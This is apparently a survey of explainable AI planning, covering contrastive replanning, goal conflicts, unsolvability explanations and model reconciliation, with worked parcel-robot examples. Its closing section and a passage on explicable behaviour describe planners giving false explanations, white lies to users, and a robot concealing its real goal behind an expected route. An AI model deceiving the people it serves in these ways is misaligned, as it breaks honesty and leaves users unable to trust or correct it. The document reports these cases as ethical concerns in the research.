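Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, give a yearly series for a much smaller set of papers. They searched eight databases for "explainable", "XAI" or "interpretable" together with words such as "survey", "review" and "challenge", and kept only English-language papers that discussed open problems or research directions.

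| Year | Papers selected |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 |
| 2018 | 12 |
| 2019 | 10 |
| 2020 | 22 |
| 2021, to 16 February | 10 |

Fifty of the 58 papers are surveys, and the other eight came from other papers' reference lists. Researchers write surveys once there is enough work to survey, so the yearly counts probably lag behind the growth of the field. They show that by 2018 the literature was large enough to need several overviews a year, but they don't measure how many original studies appeared in any year. The dip in 2019 is too small to mean much.

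### Why interest rose when it did

Opaque deep networks are the best-supported cause of the surge in work on explainable AI. Saeed and Omlin credit deep learning with making it a thriving research area, and DARPA gave opaque machine learning as the reason for its programme. The timing also fits, because researchers were already trying to explain learned models before DARPA paid its teams to do so. DARPA's call cites a 2014 technique for visualising the layers of a network, readable rule lists learned from data in 2015, and a 2016 method that explains any model from its inputs and outputs. A wish for explanations could not have been enough alone, because physicians had wanted them from medical programs decades earlier and no comparable surge followed.

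Funding made the field larger and helped give it a common name. DARPA supported a dozen teams, which started in May 2017 on a schedule running to 2021. That was too late to account for the earlier work, and probably too late to account for most of the papers at IJCAI that year. DARPA deliberately chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent". Once a label becomes popular, researchers apply it to work they would have done anyway, so a count of papers that use the label will overstate the amount of new work.

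The case that law drove the demand for explanation is weaker. Borgo and colleagues refer to a European Parliament resolution of 2017 and to the European data protection law that took effect in May 2018. These measures gave researchers a good justification to cite in their introductions and may have encouraged European funding, but DARPA justified its programme by military needs.

The evidence for public controversy is weaker still. Saeed and Omlin describe common worries that systems trained on biased data will make unfair decisions and that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. DARPA's 2016 briefing introduced the need for explanation with IBM's Watson, AlphaGo and images of military operations. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), an update on the programme, lists transport, security, medicine, finance and law alongside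 military uses. This suggests that explanation had become a civilian concern too, but a programme manager's slides are poor evidence of public opinion, and none of this evidence connects a particular controversy with a rise in research.

Planning researchers had their own motives for working on explanation. The call for the 2018 ICAPS workshop cites joint problem-solving by people and AI systems, and the trust people need as they give those systems more authority and responsibility. It mentions neither neural networks nor law. Smith and Seegebarth's group had raised similar concerns in 2012, when there was no workshop on explaining plans.

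## 2017 to 2021: Six questions for planners, and explanation by comparison

The 2017 paper that named explainable planning also set out the field's first research programme. Fox and colleagues at King's College London distinguished their subject from earlier work such as Seegebarth's causal chains. They called that work plan explanation, because it helps people understand a finished plan. Explainable planning would also have to explain the planner's decisions, including why it did not choose the alternatives.

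They illustrated each of their three motives with a situation. Trust matters to doctors who want to use a neural network for diagnosis, because they need to be confident that it has a clear rationale when it reports a cancer. Interaction matters when people work in a team with an autonomous system and it suggests something they would not have done. Transparency matters when the system makes a wrong decision, or disagrees with a person, and somebody must find out why. Most of the programme serves interaction, since it consists of six questions that a person might ask when puzzled by the planner.

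| Question | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The later action that this one makes possible, or a comparison with the action the user expected |
| Why didn't you do something else? | A flaw in the plan that uses the alternative, or a demonstration that it is no better |
| Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? | A comparison of the two plans by the measure the user has in mind |
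| Why can't you do that? | The precondition that does not hold, or the reason why no plan reaches the goal |
| Why do I need to replan now? | The fact that the rest of the plan depends on and that has turned out to be false |
| Why do I not need to replan now? | A demonstration that the plan still works, or that nothing unexpected has happened |

A user who asks "Why did you do that?" may simply want to know the causal link between an action and a later one. In an electricity network, a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to change the settings. An engineer might miss a connection between events hours apart. In a short plan the user can see such links, and Fox and colleagues think the question then usually contains a foil, an alternative to what the planner did.

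Comparing two plans requires a measure, and the user's may differ from the planner's. Many planners that handle time can minimise a plan's duration, but almost none can minimise its total cost. If the user cares about fuel and the planner only minimised time, Fox and colleagues accept that difference as a valid explanation, as long as the plan is better by the planner's own measure. To compare the plans by the user's measure, they propose running both through VAL, a program that checks a plan by carrying it out step by step on the model.

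The last two questions arise while a plan is running. In one example, an underwater vehicle inspects a site by moving between waypoints. At time 215 it detects that two waypoints are not connected, although the model includes a connection between them and the plan relies on it at time 401. The software had listed in advance the fixed facts that the plan's actions need, so it can identify the missing connection and the action that would fail, well before the vehicle gets there.

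An unexpected event does not always disrupt a plan. If a current slows the vehicle, an observer may wonder why it keeps following its original plan. Fox and colleagues suggest answering with methods that check whether a plan can still meet its time limits when some steps take longer than expected.

### Is planning better placed than deep learning?

Fox and colleagues argue that planning is well placed to meet the demand for explanation that DARPA had directed at machine learning. They write that planners "can eventually be trusted", allow easy interaction and are transparent, at least to their programmers. The first claim is a prediction, as "eventually" indicates, and the programme still had to deliver much of the easy interaction.

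The argument that planners are transparent because they make each choice by a specific, repeatable mechanism does little to distinguish them from neural networks. A trained network also repeats the same calculation when it gets the same input, and its programmers know how that calculation works. Fox and colleagues' warning against retelling the algorithm's steps weakens the argument further, because even the terms for those steps are wrong for a user. Many planners choose actions by a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal, and a dispatcher learns nothing from hearing that one action had a lower estimate than another.

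The planning model provides a much better argument, because a researcher can forbid one action in it, or add one requirement, and run the planner again knowing exactly what has changed. This works only if someone can write a correct model. Fox and colleagues say that planning has uses where learning is not an option, but some tasks, such as recognising a tumour in a scan, need learning instead. They tested neither planners nor networks on users, and they admit that nobody has a clear definition of a good explanation. Their argument shows that planners give researchers more material for explanations, but not that people understand planners better.

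### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues set a broader task in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017). They use "explainable agency" to mean an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They had in mind a robot that receives instructions, carries out a military mission with little or no contact, and then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing.

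Such an agent needs four abilities. It must explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each. It must report what it did, in as much detail as the listener wants. It must explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. And it must express all this in familiar terms, such as beliefs, goals and activities. Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four. The closest earlier work they found was van Lent's simulated soldiers and a similar program for air combat, but neither explained plans that the agent had generated itself.

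They proposed to build these abilities on an episodic memory, a record of the states, choices and reasons that came up while the agent planned and acted. Fox and colleagues instead wanted to compute what would have happened under the user's alternative. A memory can contain only what the agent considered. If the parcel robot's planner never looked at the route via the desk, its record cannot help a user who asks about the key, but a fresh run of the planner can. A fresh run produces a justification after the event, though, and may reveal nothing about how the planner reached its original choice, so a supervisor investigating an accident may need the record more.

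Langley and colleagues were also more definite about evaluation. They wanted to ask people how clear the answers were and how much they trusted the agent, and to measure whether people could predict its behaviour afterwards.

### From a question to a second plan

The six questions led to a method in which the planner tries the user's alternative. For the parcel robot, answering "why not the hall?" takes five steps.

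1. The user's words become a formal question: why does the plan not pass through the hall, rather than passing through it?
2. The foil becomes a constraint on the model. One way to do this is to add a fact, "robot has been in hall", which is false at the start. Both actions that enter the hall now make it true, and it becomes part of the goal.
3. The same planner solves the changed problem. Crossing the yard no longer satisfies the goal, so the cheapest plan fetches the key, goes to the hall and unlocks the door, at a cost of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.
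4. A validator checks the new plan against the original model. The added fact was only bookkeeping, so the plan is valid there too.
5. The user sees both plans and their costs, 8 for the hall against 7 for the yard.

If the user meant going straight through, the constraint is stricter. The plan must include the move from the depot to the hall, and the planner finds no such plan because the robot would arrive at a locked door without the key.

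How much the comparison proves depends on the planner. If the planner is optimal, a cost of 8 means that no plan through the hall has a lower cost, so the yard is the right choice. If it is satisficing, the 8 means only that the planner found nothing better before it stopped. Borgo and colleagues point out that optimal plans cannot be expected in many realistic problems that involve time and quantities. They see this as an opportunity, because a user who knows the building may suggest an improvement to the plan.

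The 2017 paper applied the method to a problem with two planetary rovers. The planner had sent Rover0 to take a rock sample, and the user asked why Rover1 did not do it. When Rover0 was barred from taking the sample, the planner found a plan in which Rover1 did all the work. The new plan lasted 63 time units, compared with 53 for the original.

A user might then ask why Rover1 does everything. When Fox and colleagues required at least one action by Rover0, the new plan only drove Rover0 to another waypoint, for no purpose. When they required Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, the planner found no plan. Their method showed that the alternatives were worse, but they had to work out the reason themselves from the details of the problem. Rover0 cannot reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carries the camera needed for the picture.

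### When the planner undoes the change

Rover0's pointless drive is an example of a common failure, in which the new plan satisfies the user's request but not its purpose. Suppose the parcel robot can walk back from the hall to the depot in 2 minutes, and the user asks why it doesn't go from the depot to the hall. The fastest plan that includes this action goes to the hall, returns to the depot and then crosses the yard, which takes 2 + 2 + 7 = 11 minutes. The user sees a pointless detour and learns nothing about the key.

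Fox and colleagues had foreseen this. They suggested forbidding the planner to return to the state in which the user made the change, but noted that it could still rejoin its old plan a few steps later. In that case, the costs to compare are those of the old and new steps between leaving the plan and rejoining it. The ban can also rule out workable plans. If the parcel robot may not return to the depot once it has entered the hall, it is stuck there, and the user is told that no plan exists even though the route by way of the desk takes only 8 minutes.

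Borgo and colleagues built XAI-PLAN, a program that can replan around a user's action in four ways. They tested it on a delivery problem with two trucks, two drivers and two packages going to different places. The user wanted to keep one truck in reserve, so they asked for both packages to go into the same truck.

Replanning from the start, with the user's loading action as an extra goal, failed to do this. The planner swapped the packages and still used both trucks. Requiring the action to happen within a certain time window produced the same plan. Replanning from the moment after the user's action put both packages in one truck but kept the earlier part of the old plan. In a version where one driver started far away, he still walked for 60 time units to reach a truck, although the delivery no longer needed him. That plan took 186 time units.

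The fourth method first plans what comes after the user's action, then plans a new beginning that leads up to it. This removed the walk and cut the total to 104. It can still lose the context of the request, because the planner may reach the user's action in circumstances other than those the user had in mind. The user's real question was about trucks, and none of the four methods could represent that.

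### Explanation as a service

In 2019 the King's College group turned the method into an add-on for existing planners. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019) argued that people in safety-critical work, such as drilling oil wells, will not accept an explanation from a planner or model they don't already trust. Their program therefore sends each changed problem to the user's own planner and checks the result against the user's own model. They expected explanations to matter most to those "responsible and accountable for authorising" a plan. Technical work on planning rarely mentioned accountability, and this mention concerned the people who approve plans rather than those affected by them.

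Their example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets to shelves. The original plan takes 20.003 time units. At one point Tom drives away from shelf 6 although a pallet is waiting there, and the user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. The program keeps the plan up to that point, puts in the user's action *B* and asks the planner to continue from the resulting state:

⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *B*, *a*′₁, …, *a*′ₙ⟩

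Here *a*₁ to *a*ᵢ₋₁ are the actions that stay the same, and *a*′₁ to *a*′ₙ are the new ones. The new starting state must account for actions still in progress, because Jerry is halfway between two shelves when Tom's plan changes.

In the new plan, which takes 23.504, Tom picks up the pallet, puts it straight back down and drives off as before. The user objects that Tom should have carried the pallet to its destination, and the program adds the requirement that Tom unload it there. The planner then has Tom drive to the destination shelf, scan it, come back for the pallet and deliver it, which takes 21.505. The program displays which actions stayed, which were added or removed, and the difference of 1.502.

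Tom probably behaves this way because the model requires a robot to scan a shelf before anyone can put a pallet on it, and a robot cannot scan while holding a pallet. The comparison shows the user how much worse the alternative is, but the user must work out this reason alone. Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge that lists of changed actions do not show how the actions depend on each other, and they propose diagrams of causal links to show these dependencies.

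They also looked for a way to rule out pointless actions, such as lifting the pallet and putting it down again. Existing algorithms can detect whether an action is redundant, meaning the plan would work without it. The program could then have the planner generate more plans until it found one that needed the user's action. Cashmore and colleagues would have preferred a constraint that guaranteed this from the start, but suspected that it might not be possible.

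### What people ask about plans

The fullest account of the method is a journal article from the same group, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021). To find out what people ask about plans, the group first showed 15 participants videos of plans in three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" and 5 were "how". They then sorted the questions by the alternative each one implied.

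| What the user asked about the plan | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan, rather than left out? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, rather than that one? | 35 |
| Why is this action missing, rather than included? | 17 |
| Why are these two actions in this order, rather than the reverse? | 10 |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 |
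| Why does this action happen at this time, rather than earlier or later by some amount? | 6 |
| Why does this action not happen in a certain period, rather than happening then? | 2 |
| Other questions, or questions about something besides the plan | 17 |

The method covers the first seven kinds, which make up 151 of the 168 questions, or about 90%. This is good evidence that contrastive questions are common, with some reservations. Krarup and colleagues report a highly statistically significant result, but their test treats the 168 questions as independent, although each participant asked about 11 of them on average. The participants also knew the model well. When planning software was first used for drilling, users mostly asked how the model worked, and they asked more about particular actions as they grew familiar with it. Finally, a question like "why is this action in the plan?" does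 not mention an alternative, so counting it as contrastive depends on the researchers' interpretation.

For the most common kind of question, the constraint forbids the action. If the parcel robot may not cross the yard, the best plan costs 8. Some people who asked may have only wanted to know the action's purpose, which Seegebarth's causal chains already explained. Mahesar and Parsons (2020), in *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning*, propose a way to answer such questions without replanning. They define a standard form of argument, in which the robot should carry out an action because the action's preconditions hold and it leads to a state where a goal holds. The user can challenge the argument with follow-up questions. The argument does not consider cost, so it would support fetching the key and crossing the yard equally.

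Krarup and colleagues call their procedure model restriction, because each question adds a constraint to the model. A user can then question the new plan, or go back to an earlier plan and try a different line of questioning. The idea comes from David Smith's work on planning as an iterative process, and Smith co-wrote both this article and the 2019 paper. Users may end up concluding that their own plan is better than any the planner has produced.

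The procedure assumes that the user and the planner agree on the objects, the actions and the goal, and essentially on the starting state. They may differ about constraints, preferences and how to measure a plan's quality. A user who wrongly believes the hall door is open needs model reconciliation, which corrects the user's understanding of the problem.

### What all the alternatives have in common

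A single alternative plan can mislead. The new plan might deliver an unrelated package with a different truck, and the user cannot tell which changes were necessary and which just happened to come out of the search. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* and proposed reporting what all plans that satisfy the user's request have in common. Two of them, Michael Cashmore and Daniele Magazzeni, had helped develop the method they criticised.

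They define a plan property as anything that is true or false of a plan, such as "delivers the parcel". Let Π be the set of plans within a given budget. Property *p* entails property *q*, written Π ⊨ *p* ⇒ *q*, if every plan in Π that has *p* also has *q*. An answer to "why not *p*?" is a list of the unwelcome properties that *p* entails.

Suppose the parcel robot has a budget of 7 minutes and two goals, delivering the parcel and passing through the hall. It can deliver by way of the yard in exactly 7 minutes, and it can enter the hall in 2. Doing both takes 8 minutes, so if the robot passes through the hall, it cannot deliver the parcel within the budget. The two goals form a minimal unsolvable goal subset, a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although every smaller subset is achievable. Eifler and colleagues proved that finding all such sets is enough to find every conflict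 of this kind.

If a third goal is to collect the key, there are seven combinations to consider.

| Goals | Cost of the cheapest plan | Possible with a budget of 7? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 7 | Yes |
| Pass through the hall | 2 | Yes |
| Collect the key | 3 | Yes |
| Pass through the hall, collect the key | 6 | Yes |
| Deliver, pass through the hall | 8 | No |
| Deliver, collect the key | 8 | No |
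| All three | 8 | No |

Delivering and passing through the hall form one minimal unsolvable subset, and delivering and collecting the key form the other. All three goals together are also impossible, but this follows from either pair. The program can find the minimal subsets by starting with all the goals and removing one at a time, stopping wherever the planner succeeds. It can also start with no goals and add them one by one, which works better when only small sets of goals are achievable.

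The answer to "why not the hall?" is now "because the robot could not deliver the parcel within 7 minutes". This is true of every possible plan, so it is stronger than a comparison with one alternative. But it leaves out the locked door, as well as the useful detail from the comparison that one more minute would be enough. A user may well ask why two goals conflict, and Eifler and colleagues name this as a problem for future work.

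The idea suits Smith's account of planning as negotiation, because it shows people which requests they have to trade against each other. In one rover problem, the answer to "why don't you take the image?" is that the rover could then take neither sample. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes a tool built on the same analysis. When the user's latest changes make the problem unsolvable, the tool's explanations focus on those changes. To resolve the conflicts, the user has to give up at least one goal from each set. For the parcel robot, that means dropping either the delivery or both the hall and the key. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that puts a language model between the user and the planner but still computes its explanations from such conflicts and corrections.

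### The cost in computing time

Answering a question by comparison requires one more run of the planner. That run may take as long as the original planning, but the user waits only for the questions they ask. Finding all the conflicts between goals can take far longer, because the number of subsets of goals, and in the worst case the number of runs, doubles with each additional goal. Three goals have 8 subsets, and 20 goals have more than a million.

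Eifler and colleagues measured how much computation this takes in practice on 1,517 tasks from planning competitions, leaving out any with 32 or more goals. They set the budget to a quarter, a half or three quarters of the lowest known cost of a plan that achieves all the goals, and allowed 30 minutes for each task. For comparison, they ran a planner that searches only for the best achievable set of goals.

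| Budget, as a share of the cheapest known cost | Tasks with all conflicts found | Tasks solved by the comparison planner |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,026 | 1,088 |
| 50% | 714 | 828 |
| 75% | 580 | 705 |

The first column of results comes from whichever version of Eifler and colleagues' program did best at each budget. The program comes surprisingly close to the comparison planner, considering that it solves a harder problem. But it failed on more than 60% of the tasks at the largest budget, which they consider the most interesting. Larger budgets are harder because the planner has to search many more possible plans.

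The full list of conflicts was often short, but one task produced 3,060 of them, more than anyone would read. Even a short list can leave the main point unstated. In a card-game problem with four suits, the program found four conflicts, one for every group of three suits. A person would say that only two suits can be finished, but the program could not draw that conclusion.

A more specific question takes less computation to answer, because the program treats the goals in the question as compulsory and looks for conflicts only among the rest. When the question named five goals, the answer contained on average fewer than seven conflicts in all but three of the problem types tested. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) later reported new algorithms that "vastly outperform the previous ones". It also extended the method to properties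 written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

### Explaining why there is no plan

Sometimes the planner finds no plan. If the user has proposed an action whose preconditions don't hold, VAL can identify the problem. It is harder to explain why a possible action leads to a dead end, or why a goal is unreachable from the start. Fox and colleagues admit that planners are usually poor at proving that no plan exists. They suggest model checking, a technique for verifying that a system can never enter a forbidden state. If the goal is treated as the forbidden state, a successful verification proves that no plan can reach it, though they add that such a proof is not yet an explanation.

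Chakraborti and colleagues describe work on certificates, which make such proofs checkable. In the version of the parcel problem with the shut yard and the lost key, the robot can only be at the depot or in the hall, and every action in one leads to the other, so the robot can never reach the clinic. These two states are a complete certificate, which anyone can check. Certificates for large problems can be very complicated, so Chakraborti and colleagues consider them useful for debugging but unsuitable for end users. Unlike Göbelbecker's excuses, the certificate does not show what would have to change, even in this small case.

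Simplifying the problem can help locate the obstacle. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) combines simplified models with landmarks, facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. A problem without a plan gives no useful landmarks, so the method takes them from a simpler version that has a plan. For the parcel robot, the simpler version could ignore that the key is missing from the desk. Every plan in this version has the robot hold the key and enter the hall before it reaches the clinic. In the real problem, the robot can enter the hall but can never hold the key, so the user learns which necessary step fails instead of only that the clinic is unreachable.

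*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a car that changes gear while its speed rises. Its method looks for a waypoint that every successful run must pass through. If the system cannot reach that waypoint, the method presents this smaller failure as the explanation.

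Sarwar notes that planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. When a planner finds no plan, the problem may be unsolvable, or the planner may be unable to solve it. Sarwar's thesis therefore uses a bounded analysis of the states a system can reach to prove that no plan exists. Without such a proof, the only justified answer to "why can't you do that?" is that the planner has not found a way.

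## 2017 to 2026: Explanation as correcting the user's picture of the problem

Replanning around a user's alternative works only if the user and the planner agree on the basic facts. In 2017, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues at Arizona State University turned to users who have some of those facts wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, they objected that earlier programs mostly explained a plan in terms of the planner's own model, and called this a "soliloquy". Such an explanation may suit an expert who is debugging the planner, but a user with a different picture of the problem will judge the plan by that picture and may think it foolish.

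Researchers call this picture the user's mental model. It can differ from the planner's model in the starting state, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed explaining a plan by correcting the mental model, a task they named model reconciliation. They look for the smallest set of true corrections that makes the planner's plan optimal in the mental model too, so that the user has no better alternative to suggest.

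### Two mistakes and one correction

Suppose the parcel robot's building also has a broken lift that would otherwise take the robot from the depot to the clinic in 9 minutes. The user believes that the lift works and that the door between the hall and the clinic is unlocked. In this mental model, the robot could go straight through the hall in 4 minutes, so crossing the yard in 7 minutes looks like a mistake.

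Let Mᴿ be the planner's model, Mᴴ the user's mental model and π* the robot's plan, which is optimal in Mᴿ. C(π, M) is the cost of a plan π in a model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. The plan needs explaining because

C(π*, Mᴴ) = 7 > C*(Mᴴ) = 4

To compare the two models, the method rewrites each as a set of short statements, Γ(M), such as "the door is unlocked at the start" or "going through the unlocked door requires the robot to be in the hall". Each correction adds or removes one statement and must bring the mental model closer to the planner's. An explanation is complete if it leads to a model M′ in which the plan π* is optimal, meaning C(π*, M′) = C*(M′). The minimally complete explanation does this with the fewest corrections.

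The user's two mistakes allow four possible models.

| Corrections made | Cheapest plan in the resulting model | Is crossing the yard optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Through the hall, 4 | No |
| The lift is broken | Through the hall, 4 | No |
| The door is locked | Across the yard, 7 | Yes |
| Both | Across the yard, 7 | Yes |

The explanation is therefore "the door is locked". The user still believes the lift can be used, but that route would take 9 minutes, so it gives them no reason to object to the 7-minute one.

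Chakraborti and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. The first lists every difference between the models, which is easy but would include the lift. The second lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan, and would produce nothing here because the user is right about crossing the yard.

### Searching through models

This method searches through models, whereas an ordinary planner searches through states of the world. It starts from the mental model and tries each correction on its own before trying pairs. After each correction, an optimal planner solves the resulting problem, and the search stops when no plan is better than the robot's. To save time, the program first tries corrections that concern either the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best, because no other correction can change how those two compare. For the parcel robot, these plans go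 through the yard and the hall, so the program tries the door before the lift.

The number of possible models doubles with each difference, so ten differences give 1,024. Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on three standard types of planning problem, using mental models made by deleting preconditions and effects at random. Where the models differed in ten ways, the shortest explanation needed two or three corrections in a block-stacking problem and one or two in a rover problem. In a logistics problem with only five differences, it needed four or five, so a user would have had to hear all or nearly all of the corrections.

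On four block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when there were three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when there were ten.

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) shows that a better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Some explanation always exists, since the program can correct every difference. But deciding whether there is an explanation with a given number of corrections is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that involve deciding whether there is a choice X such that a condition holds for every Y. Here X is a set of corrections and Y is any shorter plan, which must fail once the user has accepted the corrections. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this is harder than finding a plan of the same length. The result concerns the worst case, and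 many everyday problems may be far easier.

### Explanations that last

The shortest explanation can stop working when the user learns another true fact. The 2017 paper illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this sees the tuck as a wasted step, and the explanation "the robot must tuck its arm before moving" is enough to justify it. If the user later learns that the torso must be low as well, the plan looks wrong again, because the user still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

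A more durable explanation includes two facts, that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that the torso must be low before the robot moves. Once the user knows both, no further true fact can make the plan look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest explanation of this kind minimally monotonic. The program finds it by starting from the planner's model and putting back as many of the user's mistakes as it can while the plan stays optimal. For the parcel robot, it can put back the mistaken belief that the lift works but not the belief that the door is unlocked, so it must explain that the door is locked.

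This search took 5 to 18 minutes on block-stacking problems with ten differences, while the search for a minimally complete explanation took about two minutes at most. The longer wait may be worthwhile for a dispatcher who works with the robot every day and will keep learning about the building, but a visitor who asks once probably needs only the shorter answer.

### Uncertain beliefs and weaker reasoners

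The original method required the user's mental model to be written in PDDL and assumed that the user could find the best plan in that model as reliably as a planner. Most later work relaxed one of these assumptions. A journal version by Sreedharan et al. (2021) covers several of these extensions, along with user studies.

One extension replaces the single mental model with a set of possible ones. In *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati used such a set both to represent uncertainty about what one person believes and to explain a plan to several people at once. Suppose the dispatcher thinks the door is unlocked, while a nurse knows it is locked but thinks the robot already has the key. Both expect a 4-minute trip through the hall. "The door is locked and the robot has no key" corrects both of them, although it tells each of them something they already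 knew. When the set represents uncertainty about only one person, the program can ask that person a question first and then give a shorter explanation.

Users can also be uncertain themselves, for example when they think a door is probably open. *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* describes a method that searches for the minimum-cost set of changes that resolves the differences between the user's probabilities and the system's.

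Other users have the facts right but cannot work out what follows from them. A user who knows about the lock, the key and all the distances may not have added up the 8 minutes for the detour by the desk. Model reconciliation in its original form would return an empty explanation, because the user's mental model contains no mistake. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe methods that use the user's question to choose the simplest version of the model in which the alternative they ask about can be shown to fail. For "why not straight through the hall?", that version could leave out the yard, the desk and the lift.

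Model reconciliation can also help summarise a plan for someone who knows nothing about it. The program starts with an empty mental model and looks for the smallest set of causal links that justifies every action. This gives a way to choose among the thousands of valid proofs that Seegebarth's program could produce for a single step.

The most radical change came in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, by Sreedharan, Olmo Hernandez and colleagues, which replaced the written-out mental model with a learned predictor. Given one step of the plan and a selection of facts from the planner's model, the predictor estimates whether a user who had been told those facts would find the step understandable. The program then uses these estimates to search for the facts to reveal. People still have to label examples, but nobody has to describe everything they believe about the task.

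### Acting as people expect

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the user expects, which researchers call explicable behaviour. It chooses a plan that reaches the goal in the planner's model and is close to optimal in the user's mental model. This isn't always possible. For example, a user who thinks a locked door is unlocked may expect the robot to go through it.

Suppose instead that the user knows about the door and the lift but wrongly believes that the yard is shut. The user expects the robot to fetch the key, which takes 8 minutes. The robot can do that without explaining, or it can cross the yard in 7 minutes and explain that the yard is open. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, describe this choice as a trade-off between the burden of an explanation, such as its length, and the disadvantage of a worse plan. If one correction counts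 as half a minute, crossing the yard totals 7.5 minutes and is the better choice. If a correction counts as two minutes, because the user is busy with a patient, the total is 9 minutes and the robot should fetch the key.

A planner that makes this trade-off has to consider explanations while it is still choosing a plan. The 2020 survey reports that early attempts were too slow to be practical, but that later work made such planning no harder than ordinary planning. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their complexity paper that the later result applies to finding plans that are valid in the user's corrected model, and does not cover proving that they are also optimal there.

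The robot also needs a way to tell what people expect. In one method Sarwar describes, people label example plans, and a statistical model trained on the labels estimates how far a new plan departs from their expectations. The planner uses this estimate to guide its search.

Explicable behaviour corrects none of the user's mistakes. A dispatcher who watches the robot fetch the key every day will go on thinking that the yard is shut, and may send an urgent delivery the long way round. The robot may even have a different goal from the one the user assumes, as long as both goals lead to the same plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati imagine a robot that takes the route the user expects for photographing a swimming pool, but goes there to relax. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a framework that can produce either explicable behaviour or behaviour that is deliberately hard to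 interpret. The latter could be useful against an adversary.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to model reconciliation is that the program rarely has access to the user's mental model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume such access for robots that assist people, because those people would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe. In its method, a language model uses the user's question and the robot's data to predict how the user's mental model differs from the robot's model.

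The 2020 survey gives a more general reply, which is that the content of an explanation comes from the planner's model, and the mental model is only used to filter out what the user already knows. A bad guess about the user's mental model therefore can't make an explanation false, but it can make the explanation longer than necessary or leave out the one fact the user needed. The omission is the more serious error, though the user can ask again.

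This reply depends on the planner's model being right, because the corrections are "true" only if they agree with that model. If the model were outdated, the method would "correct" a user who was right about the door. The 2017 paper mentions that the user could respond by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but its algorithm changes only the user's beliefs. In a building that changes, it would be sensible to treat each difference between the user's beliefs and the model as a possible error in either.

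A minimal correction may also not be the one people want. Suppose the hall is closed for cleaning today and the door is locked as usual, and the user knows neither fact. Either fact rules out the hall, so there are two minimal explanations. A dispatcher planning tomorrow's deliveries would rather hear about the door. In 2019, Zahedi and colleagues found that users value equally short corrections differently. Chakraborti and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that the algorithm can accommodate such preferences by giving each correction its own weight, but someone still has to find out what the weights should be.

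Mistakes that a minimal explanation leaves uncorrected can cause trouble later. The user who still believes in the lift may send a heavy trolley that way tomorrow. In another version of the swimming pool example, the robot justifies a roundabout route by reporting rubble in two places. The user later notices that a wall has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come through the gap, which turns out to be blocked as well. A different pair of corrections would have prevented the second question, so an explanation can stay sufficient for longer without including more corrections.

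Sarwar questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all, and points out that optimal planning for hybrid systems is undecidable. The 2017 paper offers a partial answer in the form of an approximate test that avoids computing the best plan. The test has three conditions:

- The robot's plan must work in the corrected mental model.
- Either the plan must have become cheaper there, or the plan the user expected must no longer work.
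- Every action must contribute something that a later action or the goal needs.

In the parcel problem, "the door is locked" passes. But if the user thought the lift took only 5 minutes, the same correction would still pass, and the user would then ask about the lift. In the tests, the approximate method likewise gave three corrections on two logistics problems where a complete explanation needed five. It took about 36 seconds on these problems instead of 95 to 100, but it saved almost no time on the other two types of problem.

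### False explanations

The definition requires every correction to be true, but this is a separate condition that a programmer can remove. The program then searches for any change to the user's beliefs that makes the plan look optimal. The 2017 paper noted that this would allow a planner to deceive people and might raise "significant ethical concerns".

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives the example of a building search after an earthquake. Rubble blocks several passages, so a rescuer takes a winding path, and a teammate with the old floor plan asks why. A true explanation has to mention every relevant pile of rubble. Saying that a particular door is blocked would be shorter and would satisfy the teammate, but it would be false. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to encourage healthy eating.

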